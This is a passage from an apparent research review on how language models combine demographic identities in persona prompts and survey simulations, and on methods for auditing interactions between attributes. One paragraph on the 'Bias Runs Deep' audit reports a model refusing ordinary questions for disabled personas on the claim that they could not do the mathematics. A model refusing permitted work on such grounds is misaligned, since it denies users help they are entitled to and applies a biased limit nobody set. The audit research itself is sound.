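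The one-person version yields only about ten answers per question for each profile, so it needs its own calibration. With this much noise, a single attribute would win 54.9% of comparisons if the attributes truly added together and 79.1% if one truly dominated. The observed rate of about 78% gives an index of roughly 0.95. Doubling the number of answers for Mistral-7B lowered the index to 0.86. The pattern persists, but this version of the index is probably accurate only to within about 0.1.

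Explicitly telling the model to integrate both identities did not help either, nor did asking it to reason step by step before answering (chain of thought).

| A single attribute wins | Original prompt | Told to integrate both | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.4% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.7% | 83.1% | 85.5% |

Replacing the expert researcher with a neutral "survey response simulator" or with an instruction to simulate individual people changed the win rates of Gemma-2-9B and Claude Haiku 4.5 by about two points at most. The increase for Claude Haiku 4.5 may partly reflect a change in noise, since these are raw win rates. Still, neither model moved noticeably towards addition.

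Memorisation could also produce dominance, but two results count against it. OpinionQA, a public dataset based on the Pew panel, contains answers for groups defined by a single attribute but not for combined groups. A model that had memorised these figures might return the Republican answers when the prompt describes a Black Republican. If this caused dominance, it should be most common where the model's single-attribute answers are most accurate. Rennard and Xypolopoulos divided the comparisons into thirds by that accuracy and found almost no difference, with win rates of 78.5%, 78.0% and 78.7%. The single-attribute answers were also too inaccurate overall to have been copied from published tables.

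### Two separate faults

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether combining attributes properly would be enough to make the simulations accurate. They applied the additive formula to the model's own single-attribute answers instead of the real margins. The table gives the average total variation distance between each prediction and the real answers of people with two attributes.

| Prediction | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
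|---|---|---|---|
| Additive formula, real margins | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| The model's own answer for the pair | 0.238 | 0.296 | 0.345 |
| Additive formula, the model's single-attribute answers | 0.247 | 0.322 | 0.358 |

The formula works well with the real margins, but with margins from the models it does slightly worse than asking the model about the pair directly. The models therefore misjudge groups defined by a single attribute and also fail to combine attributes, but at present the first fault accounts for nearly all of the inaccuracy.

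GPT-4o-mini's average error for a pair of attributes is too large to come only from one attribute dominating the other. In the Pew data, race shifts answers by 0.080 on average, and party by 0.071. Suppose a model reproduced Republicans' answers exactly and gave the same answers for Black Republicans. If the effects of the two attributes are additive, its error would be about 0.08 on a typical question, the average shift that race produces. GPT-4o-mini's average error for a pair is three times as large.

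Part of the rest is the general error about Americans, and part comes from shifts of the wrong size or direction. GPT-4o-mini nearly doubles the average shift for gender, from 0.039 to 0.074, and for party, from 0.071 to 0.130. Its average shift for race is the right size, but its answers to individual questions can still be wrong. On a question about job worries, real Hispanic respondents' answers differed from the population's by 0.23, while the simulated Hispanic respondents answered exactly like the simulated population.

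Other studies also find that an attribute can have too much or too little influence on a model's answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for the models. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026), replacing the entire identity in prompts for Mistral-7B moved its predictions by less than 2% of their error.

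Some of the apparent error may reflect real changes in opinion. Pew conducted its interviews between 2017 and 2021, the models' training data end between 2024 and 2026, and the prompts do not specify a year. Such changes would inflate the distance of 0.238 but would not affect the comparison between the model's own shifts, which uses no survey data.

A researcher who has reliable margins for Black respondents and for Republicans can therefore estimate the views of Black Republicans more accurately by adding the two shifts than by asking any of these models. Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend multilevel regression and poststratification as the standard simulations should have to beat. Dominance reduces accuracy only slightly for now, but it affects whose views disappear, because the models drop race and religion more often than their real influence warrants.

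*Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) proposes a simulator designed to add attributes together. It trains a small add-on to the model for each attribute value, such as Muslim or woman, and combines the add-ons that match a profile. The formula sums the attributes' shifts in the scores that the model converts into answer probabilities, which avoids impossible results such as 120% approval. It assumes that attributes are independent of each other once the question and the answer are known. This design could prevent one attribute from dominating, but the recombination test suggests it would improve accuracy only if each separate shift were right.

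### Evidence from other studies

No one appears to have independently replicated the contest or published a rebuttal. The contest covered only short demographic labels and closed questions that Pew asked Americans in English. Much of the related work cannot confirm or refute its findings because those studies score groups defined by a single attribute. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), for example, gives each simulated person a detailed description but compares the results with groups such as people aged 30 to 49.

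The earlier study *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. The errors differed between groups defined by several attributes in ways that tests of single attributes would have missed. This is consistent with the models failing to combine attributes, but it doesn't show that one attribute dominates.

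Research on longer prompts partly supports the idea that a model uses one attribute and ignores the rest. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, conclude from earlier work that adding attributes does not reliably improve predictions, although they cite a study by Xie and colleagues in which it did. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports a case in which each attribute improved a model's judgements of text when used alone, but combining them reduced the gains. Ignoring the extra attributes would have left the model's accuracy unchanged, so the decline means that they still influence its answers. This fits a model that weights attributes unevenly better than one that uses only one of them.

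The audit by Rahul and colleagues seems to point the other way, but it tests additivity differently. It covered 738 pairs of identity values in 13 open models and found that, on average, only 3.0% of the pairs departed detectably from an additive prediction. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compare a prompt that names two attributes with prompts that name only one. In the audit, every persona has six attributes, and a regression estimates the effect of each one within those full descriptions. If a model responds to caste when it appears alone but always ignores it when the prompt also mentions religion, Rennard and Xypolopoulos's method would detect dominance. The regression would assign caste an effect of zero and find no interaction, so a model can pass this kind of additivity test while ignoring part of its prompt.

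## Which identity dominates

Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the attribute a model retains barely tracks which attribute has more influence on real people's answers. If the two always matched, dominance would do little harm. A simulated Black Republican could answer a tax question like any Republican and a question about policing like any Black American, and come close to the real group on both.

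### Retention and real influence

Rennard and Xypolopoulos looked at cases, each a pair of attributes and a question, where one attribute's error matched the model's error for the pair better than the sum of the two errors did. They then checked whether that attribute was also the one that matters more to real people, meaning the one whose group gives answers farther from the population's. It was in 53.3% to 57.9% of cases across the eight models. They estimated the chance rate by shuffling the survey labels 500 times within each wave and each pair of dimensions, which gave 50.4% to 52.2%.

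Party accounts for nearly all of that small margin. Models keep it in 54% to 62% of cases where it matters more than the attribute it is paired with, and in 42% to 47% of cases where it matters less. For every other attribute, how often models keep it hardly depends on the question.

The researchers also compared how often models keep an attribute with how often that attribute has more influence in the survey. For example, if race matters more than the other attribute in 60% of cases and a model keeps it in 50%, race has a deficit of 10 points. Pooled over the five models that covered all 15 waves, gender had a surplus of 12.5 points and income a surplus of 3.0, while religion had a deficit of 5.0 and race a deficit of 9.5. Race had a deficit on all 15 topics, including one of 11.4 points in the wave about racial issues, where one would most expect a model to use it.

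The gender figure is less stable than the race figure. The older models' surplus for gender was only 2.3 points on the two waves that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also answered.

| Two waves, in points | Older models | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −7.3 | −6.2 | −8.0 |
| Religion | −3.0 | −1.7 | −3.1 |
| Gender | +2.3 | −1.0 | |

GPT-5.5 has somewhat smaller deficits than the older models, but Claude Sonnet 5 does not, so newer models have not clearly improved on this point.

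### Minority values

The totals for race and religion hide large differences between their values. These are GPT-4o-mini's figures:

| Race | Points | Religion | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +16.3 | Protestant | +6.4 |
| Black | −19.0 | Catholic | +3.9 |
| Asian | −19.0 | Atheist | −20.7 |
| Mixed race | −19.3 | Jewish | −23.0 |
| Hispanic | −22.3 | | |

Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that models discard minority identities and keep majority ones too often. This is true relative to the identities' real influence, but the figures could arise even if a model treated minority and majority identities alike. Suppose White people are 65% of a population and their approval of a policy is 10 points above everyone else's. Because they make up most of the population, their approval is only 3.5 points from the average, while everyone else's is 6.5 points from it. "White" will therefore seldom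 be the more influential attribute in a pair, and a minority value often will be. A model that chose at random which attribute to keep would keep "White" more often than its real influence warrants, and minority values less often.

Across pairings of demographic dimensions, models keep a given attribute about half the time (43% to 53%), even though it is the more influential of the two in 22% to 78% of cases. Much of this deficit comes from failing to give minority identities the extra weight they need. When simulating a Black Republican, for example, models drop race on the questions where it would have changed the answer.

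Sampling noise probably makes some of these deficits look too large. Even with 100 respondents, the noise floor can come close to religion's average shift in the survey, only 0.088. The comparison uses the observed distances, so a small group such as Jewish respondents can appear to be the more influential identity just because few of them answered.

### The case for politics as the main driver

Many researchers would have expected party or ideology to have the most influence. Fröhling and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Giorgi and colleagues, which described personas by age, gender, race, political ideology and substance use. Ideology seemed to affect the generated answers most and gender least.

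*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect sizes. The study used 2,700 short biographies that crossed political ideology with race, gender, age and education, and put questions from American, British and Australian election surveys to ten models. Partial η² is the share of variation that an attribute explains after setting aside what the other attributes explain. In the seven open-weight models, it was between 0.124 and 0.370 for ideology and at most 0.019 for any other attribute.

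The design favours ideology because all the questions concern contentious politics, such as immigration and gun control, and the biography states the person's ideology outright, while race or education can only hint at a political view. The biographies describe the user rather than a persona for the model to adopt, so the study measures how far a model's own stance moves towards the user.

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, ideology and personality. They had four models use these personas to judge 131 everyday conflicts between people who know each other, rating who was more to blame on a scale from 1 to 5. Ideology and personality had the strongest and most consistent effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least, and authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most. Social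 class had no significant effect. The result extends the evidence for ideology's influence beyond party politics to moral judgement. But the analysis takes each attribute separately and averages over the others, so it doesn't show which of two attributes would prevail in a given persona.

More limited evidence also suggests that political identity has a strong influence. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025), party changed agreement with conspiracy beliefs more than race or sex did, although all three had some effect. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) compared seven models and found that explicit ideological cues affected the larger ones more. Ideology also stands out in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), but there it predicts how inaccurate a simulation will be, and an attribute can be hard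 to simulate without having much influence on the answers. Models did worst on conservative groups and about equally well across race and gender.

### Questions on which politics matters less

The ranking of identities changes with the questions asked. *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026) had 24 personas rate the mood of urban images from −2 to +2. Low-income personas averaged −0.32 and high-income personas −0.04. Conservative and progressive personas differed by only 0.10 points, and male and female personas did not differ. Even the income effect was tiny compared with the variation between individual ratings (effect size 0.071 on a scale up to 1).

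A similar study, *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* (2026), measured how much more alike the wording of answers was within a group than between groups. When personas explained their judgements, this difference was largest for economic status in both models, at 0.062 in Qwen3-VL and 0.101 in Gemma4. Political orientation came second in Qwen3-VL, and personality came second in Gemma4. Plain descriptions of the images hardly varied.

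*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gave each persona 31 attributes from one real respondent to the European Social Survey. Income and health had the largest effect on simulated life satisfaction, while country had the largest effect on answers about political influence. This suggests that a model can give more weight to relevant attributes when the prompt offers many. The result is more favourable than the near-chance figure from the Pew data, but the two studies measure different things. The European study ranks attributes by their average effect on one question, whereas Rennard and Xypolopoulos compare two attributes at a time over more than a thousand questions.

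### How party can lead and still lose

In the Pew simulations, when a prompt named only one attribute, political party moved GPT-4o-mini's answers most on 12 of the 15 topics. Among real respondents, religion was the strongest attribute on most topics, race led on crime and the economy, and party led only on the political topics. The correlation between the model's ranking of attributes and the respondents' ranking averaged 0.36. For the other models it was 0.46 to 0.55, and party still ranked first. Researchers who varied one attribute at a time would reasonably conclude that party dominates.

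The order is different when attributes are compared in pairs. Measured by a model's own shifts, without survey data, party beat race in 73% of cases and religion in 72%, but lost to age, education and income. Across all pairings, age won most often (63%). Race won 39% and religion 35%, and both lost to all the other attributes.

Most of the studies that name politics as the main driver compare it with race and gender, and party does have more influence than race. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also included age and education, and there their result differs from the Pew one. The most likely reason is the subject matter. A statement that the user is conservative nearly determines the answer to a question about gun control, but it is a weak guide to how much someone worries about bills or trusts scientists, and most Pew waves consist largely of questions like these. A pairwise comparison on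 election questions alone would settle the point, but nobody has run one yet.

How strongly an attribute affects answers by itself does not predict whether it will dominate in a pair. Religion alone shifts GPT-4o-mini's answers by 0.093 and gender alone by 0.074, yet gender dominates when the prompt names both. Party has the largest separate effect on most topics, but age dominates when the two are paired. These results are averages over many questions, so they don't show what happened on any single question. They are still the best evidence that models suppress race and religion when identities are combined, because group size and survey noise can't affect a comparison between a model's own answers.

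### Salience and relevance

An attribute can have a strong effect because it is salient to the model, meaning that the model reacts strongly to it wherever it appears. Political party is the clearest example. GPT-4o-mini exaggerates the effect of party and treats it as the leading attribute even on topics where Americans divide more by race or religion.

The wording of the prompt can also make an attribute more or less noticeable. A label states an ethnicity, while a name such as "Ms. Garcia" leaves the model to infer it. The evidence on which works better is mixed and comes from different tasks. Names did better on the survey questions that Lutz and colleagues used, but Giorgi and colleagues got better results from explicit attributes when they had models label and generate text. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), adding explicit attributes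 to a politician's name made simulated votes more accurate for groups at the political edges. It also increased the model's existing tendency to overpredict votes in favour by centre-left politicians.

A prompt can convey identity without a label or a name. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers let ChatGPT infer a user's politics from earlier conversation and then asked eight questions on other topics. The answers followed the pattern of Republican or Democratic voters. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of conveying identity across seven models and four tasks. For a given attribute, the cues produced broadly similar average responses but different gaps between groups. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from a single cue, especially a very explicit one.

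A ranking of attributes can depend on how the prompt conveys them. If a prompt states a person's party but implies their race through a surname, party may dominate because of the wording. Rennard and Xypolopoulos avoid this problem by stating every attribute as a label, so their ranking may not carry over to conversations in which people reveal their identities indirectly.

Whether an attribute is relevant depends on the question and the people who answer it. Race is relevant to the Pew questions on crime because real answers differ more by race than by anything else. A model can also use an irrelevant attribute. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues tested nine models on 27 tasks, using personas with details such as a name or a favourite colour, which should make no difference to a task with a correct answer. Performance fell by up to 30 percentage points, according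 to Fröhling and colleagues' summary.

Choosing attributes for a prompt by how well they predict human labels can lower a model's agreement with those labels. On one of the annotation tasks in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, age was the best predictor of how people labelled texts, but adding it to the prompt lowered the agreement between Google's Gemma model and human labels from 0.248 to 0.152. Race was the weakest predictor but the only attribute that significantly improved any model. The predictors were close together (0.316 for age, 0.302 for race), so their exact ranking means little.

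### Order in the prompt

Rennard and Xypolopoulos listed attributes in a fixed order, so a preference for whichever came first could have looked like a preference for certain identities. They therefore reversed the order for one survey wave and two models.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same attribute kept after reversal | 76% | 88% |
| First-listed attribute kept, original order | 48% | 46.9% |
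| First-listed attribute kept, reversed order | 52% | 54.1% |

Being listed first gives an attribute no general advantage. Averaged over both orders, the first-listed attribute won 50.0% of the time in Gemma-2-9B and 50.5% in Claude Haiku 4.5. Retention is also not mostly random variation between runs, since a random choice would have changed in about half the cases. A model's preferences between attributes can be stable and still barely depend on which attribute matters.

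Order may still have narrower effects. Nearly a quarter of Gemma-2-9B's retained attributes changed after the reversal. Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute these changes to near-ties, which is plausible, but only a second run in the original order would show how many would have changed anyway. The test also combined only two attributes, far fewer than many prompts contain. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, a block of 21 personal values always came directly before the question, a fixed order that the study lists as a limitation. The Pew test shows little about what order does in a prompt of that length.

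### Training after the base model

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This second stage, post-training, is an obvious possible cause of the deficits because developers use it to make models cautious about race and religion. If that caution caused the deficits, they should be absent or much smaller in base models.

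Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so they presented the task as an unfinished database of survey records. The first two records, about weather forecasts and commuting, were complete and showed the format, and the model had to fill in the next one. They gave the tuned versions the same document and also tested Llama in its usual chat format.

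| In points | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, base model | −10.8 | −5.3 |
| Change after post-training | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Further change with chat format | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Smallest post-training change the test could reliably detect | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Mistral, base model | −7.3 | −3.6 |
| Change after post-training | −1.2 | +1.9 |
| Smallest post-training change the test could reliably detect | 5.8 | 5.3 |

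The deficits existed before post-training, so post-training cannot have created them, though it could have changed them somewhat. In Llama, the test could have missed a change of up to about half the original deficit. The test is weaker still for religion in Mistral, where the smallest change it could detect is larger than the whole deficit. The comparison treats post-training as a whole and covers only two small open models, so it cannot rule out that post-training contributes to the deficits in GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, whose base versions are not public.

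It also doesn't explain why politics influences chatbots so strongly. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite earlier research showing that training on human preferences made models more likely to agree with their users. That could explain why a model moves towards a conservative user's views, even if the neglect of race in personas began earlier.

### Associations in the training text

With order and post-training largely ruled out as causes, Rennard and Xypolopoulos suggest that the deficits reflect norms in the models' training text. Writers may spell out what distinguishes Republicans from Democrats but say less about what distinguishes religious or racial groups. Ignorance of the groups does not explain the deficits, because the base models had clearly learned some differences. Base Llama's answers for different values of the same dimension were 0.19 to 0.23 apart on average, compared with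 0.07 to 0.15 for real people.

This explanation remains an inference by elimination, because nobody has examined the training text or trained otherwise identical models on different text. Group size and survey noise could also explain the data, since they would produce the observed pattern of similar deficits in every model, on every topic, and both before and after post-training. The results when a model's own shifts compete suggest that measurement is not the only cause, but they don't show how much of the 9.5-point deficit for race comes from the model.

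### Caste, region and nationality

Most of this evidence concerns American identities. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a persona's nationality affected its moral judgements, with French personas blaming the narrator least and Chinese personas most. Nationality did not consistently affect which moral values, such as care or loyalty, the personas favoured. For the European Social Survey personas, country can also be the leading attribute on some questions.

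For India, *RupeeBias* (2026) covers 87 identifiers for caste, religion, region, gender, disability, and urban or rural location. Each of its identity statements, such as "I am Muslim", names only one attribute, so it cannot show how models respond when a user mentions two. Rahul and colleagues combine caste with religion and other attributes, but they look for interactions rather than for which attribute dominates. It is unknown whether a model told that someone is both Dalit and Muslim would use caste, religion or both. American results are a poor guide, particularly if models' neglect of race and religion comes from how people write about them in English.

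## Factorial audits of additive and interactive effects

Researchers can also study how a model combines identities without comparing its answers to people's. In a factorial audit, they write descriptions of people whose attributes vary independently, give the model the same task for each description, and compare the outputs. The simplest version uses four descriptions that differ only in caste and class: a rich Brahmin, a rich Dalit, a poor Brahmin and a poor Dalit. If the model rates the rich Dalit 2 points below the rich Brahmin, and the poor Dalit 5 points below the poor Brahmin, the effect of caste depends on class. The interaction is the difference between these two gaps, 3 points.

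Because every caste is equally common in every class, the estimated effect of one attribute isn't mixed with the effect of the other, as can happen in a survey. But some of the descriptions fit very few real people. The results also show only how a model reacts to labels, so the effects of two identities could be exactly additive even if the model portrays both inaccurately.

### When a combination stands out without interacting

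Many audits call a combination of attributes intersectional if it lies farther from a reference group than either attribute alone. Rahul and colleagues call this the single-attribute baseline. In their example, one attribute shifts anxiety by 3 points and the other shifts depression by 4, which puts a Muslim woman a straight-line distance of 5 points from a Hindu man. She meets the criterion even though the two attributes don't interact.

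They prove when this happens. Let u and v be the shifts of the two attributes, with v the shorter one. If the attributes simply add, the combination lies at u + v, and its squared distance from the reference exceeds that of u alone by

‖u + v‖² − ‖u‖² = ‖v‖² + 2·u·v

This is positive whenever u·v > −½‖v‖². In the example, the two shifts concern different traits, so u·v is zero and the condition holds. For two shifts of equal length, it holds when the angle between them is less than 120 degrees. So most additive combinations meet the criterion, and the only exceptions are those whose attributes produce strongly opposing shifts.

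The criterion can also miss real interactions. Suppose that being a woman raises attributed anxiety by 3 points and being Muslim lowers it by 4. If the effects add, a Muslim woman is 1 point from the reference. An interaction that moved her 2 points in either direction would leave her at most 3 points away, which is less than the 4 points for being Muslim alone. Direction also matters in the original example, where an interaction of 1.5 points moves the Muslim woman from 5 points away to 6.5 if it points the same way as her combined shift, but only to about 5.2 if it is at a right angle to that shift.

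The significance tests in these audits measure only whether identity has any effect at all, so they cannot establish that attributes interact. Rahul and colleagues reproduced such a test by shuffling the identity labels among the personas, which removes both the interactions and each attribute's own effect. Because models respond to single attributes, many combinations look exceptional compared with the shuffled data, even without interactions.

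### Distance from the additive prediction

Rahul and colleagues instead measure how far a combination lies from the point that addition predicts. They fit a regression in which every value of every attribute has its own effect and there are no interaction terms:

ŷ = c + β_gender + β_age + β_orientation + β_class + β_religion + β_caste

Here ŷ is a whole profile of predicted scores, such as nine personality and mental health traits, and c is a constant. The additive residual distance of a pair of values a and b is

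δ_ab = ‖ (1/n_ab) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) ‖

where the sum runs over the n_ab personas who have both values. In other words, one averages the gaps between actual and predicted profiles and takes the length of the result. For the Muslim woman, the distance is 0 without an interaction and 1.5 with one, whichever way it points. The regression includes all six attributes so that a group that happens to contain more poor personas than usual does not look like an interaction.

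Chance alone makes δ larger than zero. To find out by how much, the researchers keep each persona's predicted profile, randomly flip the sign of its residual (the gap y − ŷ), add the two back together, and recompute δ. They repeat this 2,000 times. If an interaction pushes every member of a group up 2 points, flipping turns about half of those residuals into −2, and their average falls to about zero. This procedure, known as the Freedman–Lane null, removes only the interactions, because the effects of single attributes are part of the prediction.

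Small groups vary more by chance, so the researchers standardise each group's distance before comparing them. They take the highest score of any pair in each artificial dataset, and flag a pair in the audit only if its score exceeds 95% of these highest scores. If an audit has no interactions, this should produce one or more false flags only 5% of the time.

### The benchmark

Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets from the answers of three real models to compare methods. They kept the effect of each attribute but removed every interaction, so any pair that a method flagged was a false positive. In other versions, they added interactions of known size. The results below use trait scores before rounding.

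| Method | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute criterion, shuffled labels | 66.1 | 48% | 6% |
| Single-attribute criterion, Freedman–Lane null | 0.03 | 32% | 99% |
| Additive residual distance, Freedman–Lane null | 0.09 | 84% | 99% |

The better null eliminates nearly all the false flags, but the single-attribute criterion still misses two thirds of the interactions, again because of their direction. For an interaction of 0.4 standard deviations in the same direction as the combined shift, the two criteria do about equally well with the better null, finding 43% and 38%. For an interaction at a right angle to that shift, the single-attribute criterion finds none and the additive residual distance finds 53%. Such an interaction could mean, for example, that a combination changes a trait that neither label affects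 on its own.

The gap between 32% and 84% probably overstates the advantage of the additive residual distance, because the planted interactions copied a pattern that this method had already detected in real answers. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. In another test, they planted interactions in five random pairs and compared their method with separate regressions for each outcome. Their method found 95% of the planted interactions on trait scores, compared with 88% for the regressions, but only 56% on individual questions, compared with 84% for the regressions.

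### Rounded answers

Questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and rounding can create an interaction in the answers even when two attributes have additive effects on the unrounded score. Suppose a persona's unrounded score is 2.2, scores above 2.5 round to 3, and each attribute adds 0.2. Either attribute alone raises the score to 2.4, which still rounds to 2, but both together raise it to 2.6, which rounds to 3.

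When answers were rounded and no interactions were planted, the additive residual distance produced at least one false flag in 20% of datasets, four times the intended rate. This figure excludes flags on pairs where rounding alone creates a detectable interaction, and each dataset had about three such pairs. Counting those flags as errors, as the study's preregistration implies, raises the rate to 40%. The published alternatives, including MAIHDA, did worse.

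In a control, the researchers kept the rounded noise but made the averages exactly additive, and the flag rate returned to 4.7%. The test therefore works, and the extra flags come from interactions that exist in the rounded answers. These flags are errors only if an auditor wants to measure the tendency behind a model's answers rather than the answers themselves.

### Thirteen models and 10,000 Indian personas

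The audit used 10,000 artificial Indian personas who vary in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. Each persona appears in one of 50 everyday scenes, such as waiting at a ferry landing, with one sentence per attribute. The models rated each persona on 82 questionnaire items about personality, empathy, enjoyment of thinking, anxiety and depression. For one item, the model rates how far it agrees that the person is the life of the party. Rahul and colleagues assigned the attributes independently, except that they paired each caste only with religions in which it occurs. They tested the 738 pairs of attribute values that at least 50 personas share.

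Across 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters, the additive residual distance flagged an average of 22 pairs (3.0%) on the nine trait scores. The older single-attribute criterion, with shuffled labels, flagged an average of 52 (7.1%), and both methods flagged only about nine of the same pairs. The older criterion therefore missed more than half of the pairs that the additive residual distance detected, and most of the pairs it flagged had no detectable interaction.

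The 3.0% figure depends on how the researchers summarise the answers. On the individual questions, the same method flagged 55 pairs, or 7.5%. Some of these may result from rounding, but averaging the answers into trait scores also loses information.

Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation make up less than 2% of the tested pairs but account for a third of the flags on trait scores. Transgender interacts with both queer and heterosexual in all 13 models, and man interacts with queer in 12. These findings are not independent, because one strong interaction also distorts the additive predictions for related pairs. After the researchers allowed for the interaction between transgender and queer, the one between man and queer remained in only four of the 12 models.

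The models attribute more extraversion and less anxiety to queer transgender personas than the sum of the two labels' separate effects would predict. These differences are small, with a typical model lowering anxiety by 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21. This may be because the labels overlap in meaning, so the second adds little to the first, but the study does not test this.

The direction of the effect also changes with the prompt wording. The researchers tested two reworded versions of the prompts on 12 models. Anxiety was lower than predicted in five models under one version and in one under the other, compared with seven under the original. Gender identity and orientation still interacted in most models. In a new sample of 5,000 personas, about half of all flagged pairs were flagged again, including the two transgender pairs in all five models tested. It is therefore fairly certain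 that models treat gender identity and orientation as connected, but not that this connection leads them to attribute less anxiety to queer transgender people.

The audit cannot show whether any of these interactions is a mistake, because real people who are both transgender and queer may also depart from the additive prediction. Rahul and colleagues propose giving people the same questionnaires, which would show whether they do.

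### Caste and class

No pair that includes a caste showed an interaction in more than four of the 13 models. But the dataset has 31 caste labels, so a combination of caste and class has only about 50 personas on average. 47 such combinations were too small to test. Rahul and colleagues therefore wrote four versions of the same persona that differ only in two labels, as in the example of rich and poor Brahmins and Dalits.

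| Labels changed | Median size of interaction | Models in which it clearly exceeds the control |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 |
| Control: adult to senior citizen, middle to upper middle class | 0.47 | |

The interaction between caste and class is about as large as the one between gender identity and orientation. Models typically describe a poor working-class Dalit as more conscientious, less extraverted and less neurotic than the sum of the two labels' separate effects would predict. Unlike a pollster, an auditor who suspects an interaction in a particular combination can write as many matched personas as the test needs.

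### Earlier audits by the same standard

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, used 24 datasets on subjects such as law, physics and programming to test whether a persona affects how accurately a model answers questions. With the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, the physically disabled and religious personas scored at least 35% lower than a persona described only as human. In many cases the output was a refusal to answer, for example on the grounds that a physically disabled person could not do the mathematics.

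Gupta and colleagues also combined personas, as in "an Asian Trump Supporter", and found that this could either amplify or diminish the bias. Neither result alone is evidence of an interaction. If one persona lowers a model's accuracy by 5 points and another lowers it by 10, the combined loss would be 15 points if the effects were additive, which is worse than either alone. A combined loss of 8 points would be an interaction, even though it falls between the two individual losses. The models they tested are now of historical interest, but the same reasoning applies to any audit that reports only whether a combination makes a bias larger or smaller.

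A different design compares an attribute's effect alone with its effect in company. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, told four models a user's age, gender and culture, in 315 combinations that include leaving attributes out. They then gave the models 300 real accounts of emotional experiences. The models had to name the user's emotion in one task and write a reply in another. For an attribute a and an account s, the effect on a score Y is

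alone: average of Y(s, a) − Y(s, no attributes)

in combination: average of Y(s, a, others) − Y(s, others)

If the attributes' effects only add, the two are equal, so a reliable difference is evidence of an interaction. The single-attribute criterion cannot provide this evidence. We cannot tell from the difference which other attribute is responsible, and opposite interactions could cancel out in the average.

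In Llama-3-70B, many effects shrank when the prompt contained other attributes. The clearest case is the effect of a user being over 55 on how far the reply explores feelings the user has not mentioned, scored from 0 to 2. When age was the only attribute, the effect was −0.667 in the study's summary table but −0.206 in its detailed table, so its exact size is uncertain. By either figure, it nearly vanished when combined with other attributes, falling to −0.003.

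Malik and colleagues also report reversals, some very small. For example, the male label changed attributed anger by −0.005 alone and +0.003 in combination, on a scale where most values lie between 0 and 0.2. The effects that shrink in combination are better evidence, and they fit averaging or dominance better than addition.

According to Rahul and colleagues, several more recent audits use versions of the single-attribute criterion. They include *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), on explanations written for students in India and the United States, and *ABLEIST* (2026), on disabled candidates in hiring scenarios. One version measures distance from the most privileged combination, and another tests whether a second attribute moves the answers further than the first alone. On the benchmark, both versions produced false positives in every dataset, and only about 1% of their flags were correct.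 Rahul and colleagues did not reanalyse the audits' own data, so the interactions those audits report could still be real.

Other hiring audits, such as the one by An and colleagues (2024) on race, ethnicity and gender, vary only a few attributes within one task. They can detect unequal treatment, but they too need an additive prediction to show that two attributes interact.

*HInter* (2025), a tool for finding hidden bias, flags a case when swapping two identity words changes the answer but swapping either word alone does not. The rounding example meets this condition without any interaction on the hidden scale. When Rahul and colleagues applied the rule to their matched personas, it flagged every comparison in every model, including the control. It also flagged nearly every question in additive simulated data.

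Unequal treatment can be real even when a claim of interaction is false. If a model penalises applicants once for their caste and again for their poverty, poor Dalits fare worst and have good reason to complain, even if the penalties only add. The remedy depends on whether the effects add or interact. Removing each separate bias would solve an additive problem, but an interaction could remain after an auditor had checked caste and class one at a time.

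### The choice of scale

Whether two attributes interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose a model screening otherwise identical résumés rejects 10% of applicants with neither of two attributes, 20% of those with only one, and 30% of those with both. In percentage points, each attribute adds 10 to the rejection rate, so there is no interaction.

Adding effects in log-odds multiplies the odds. The odds of rejection are 1 to 9 with neither attribute and 1 to 4 with either one alone, so each attribute multiplies them by 2.25. If the effects only added, the odds with both would be 0.5625, which is a rejection rate of 36%. The actual rate is 30%, so a logistic regression would give a negative interaction.

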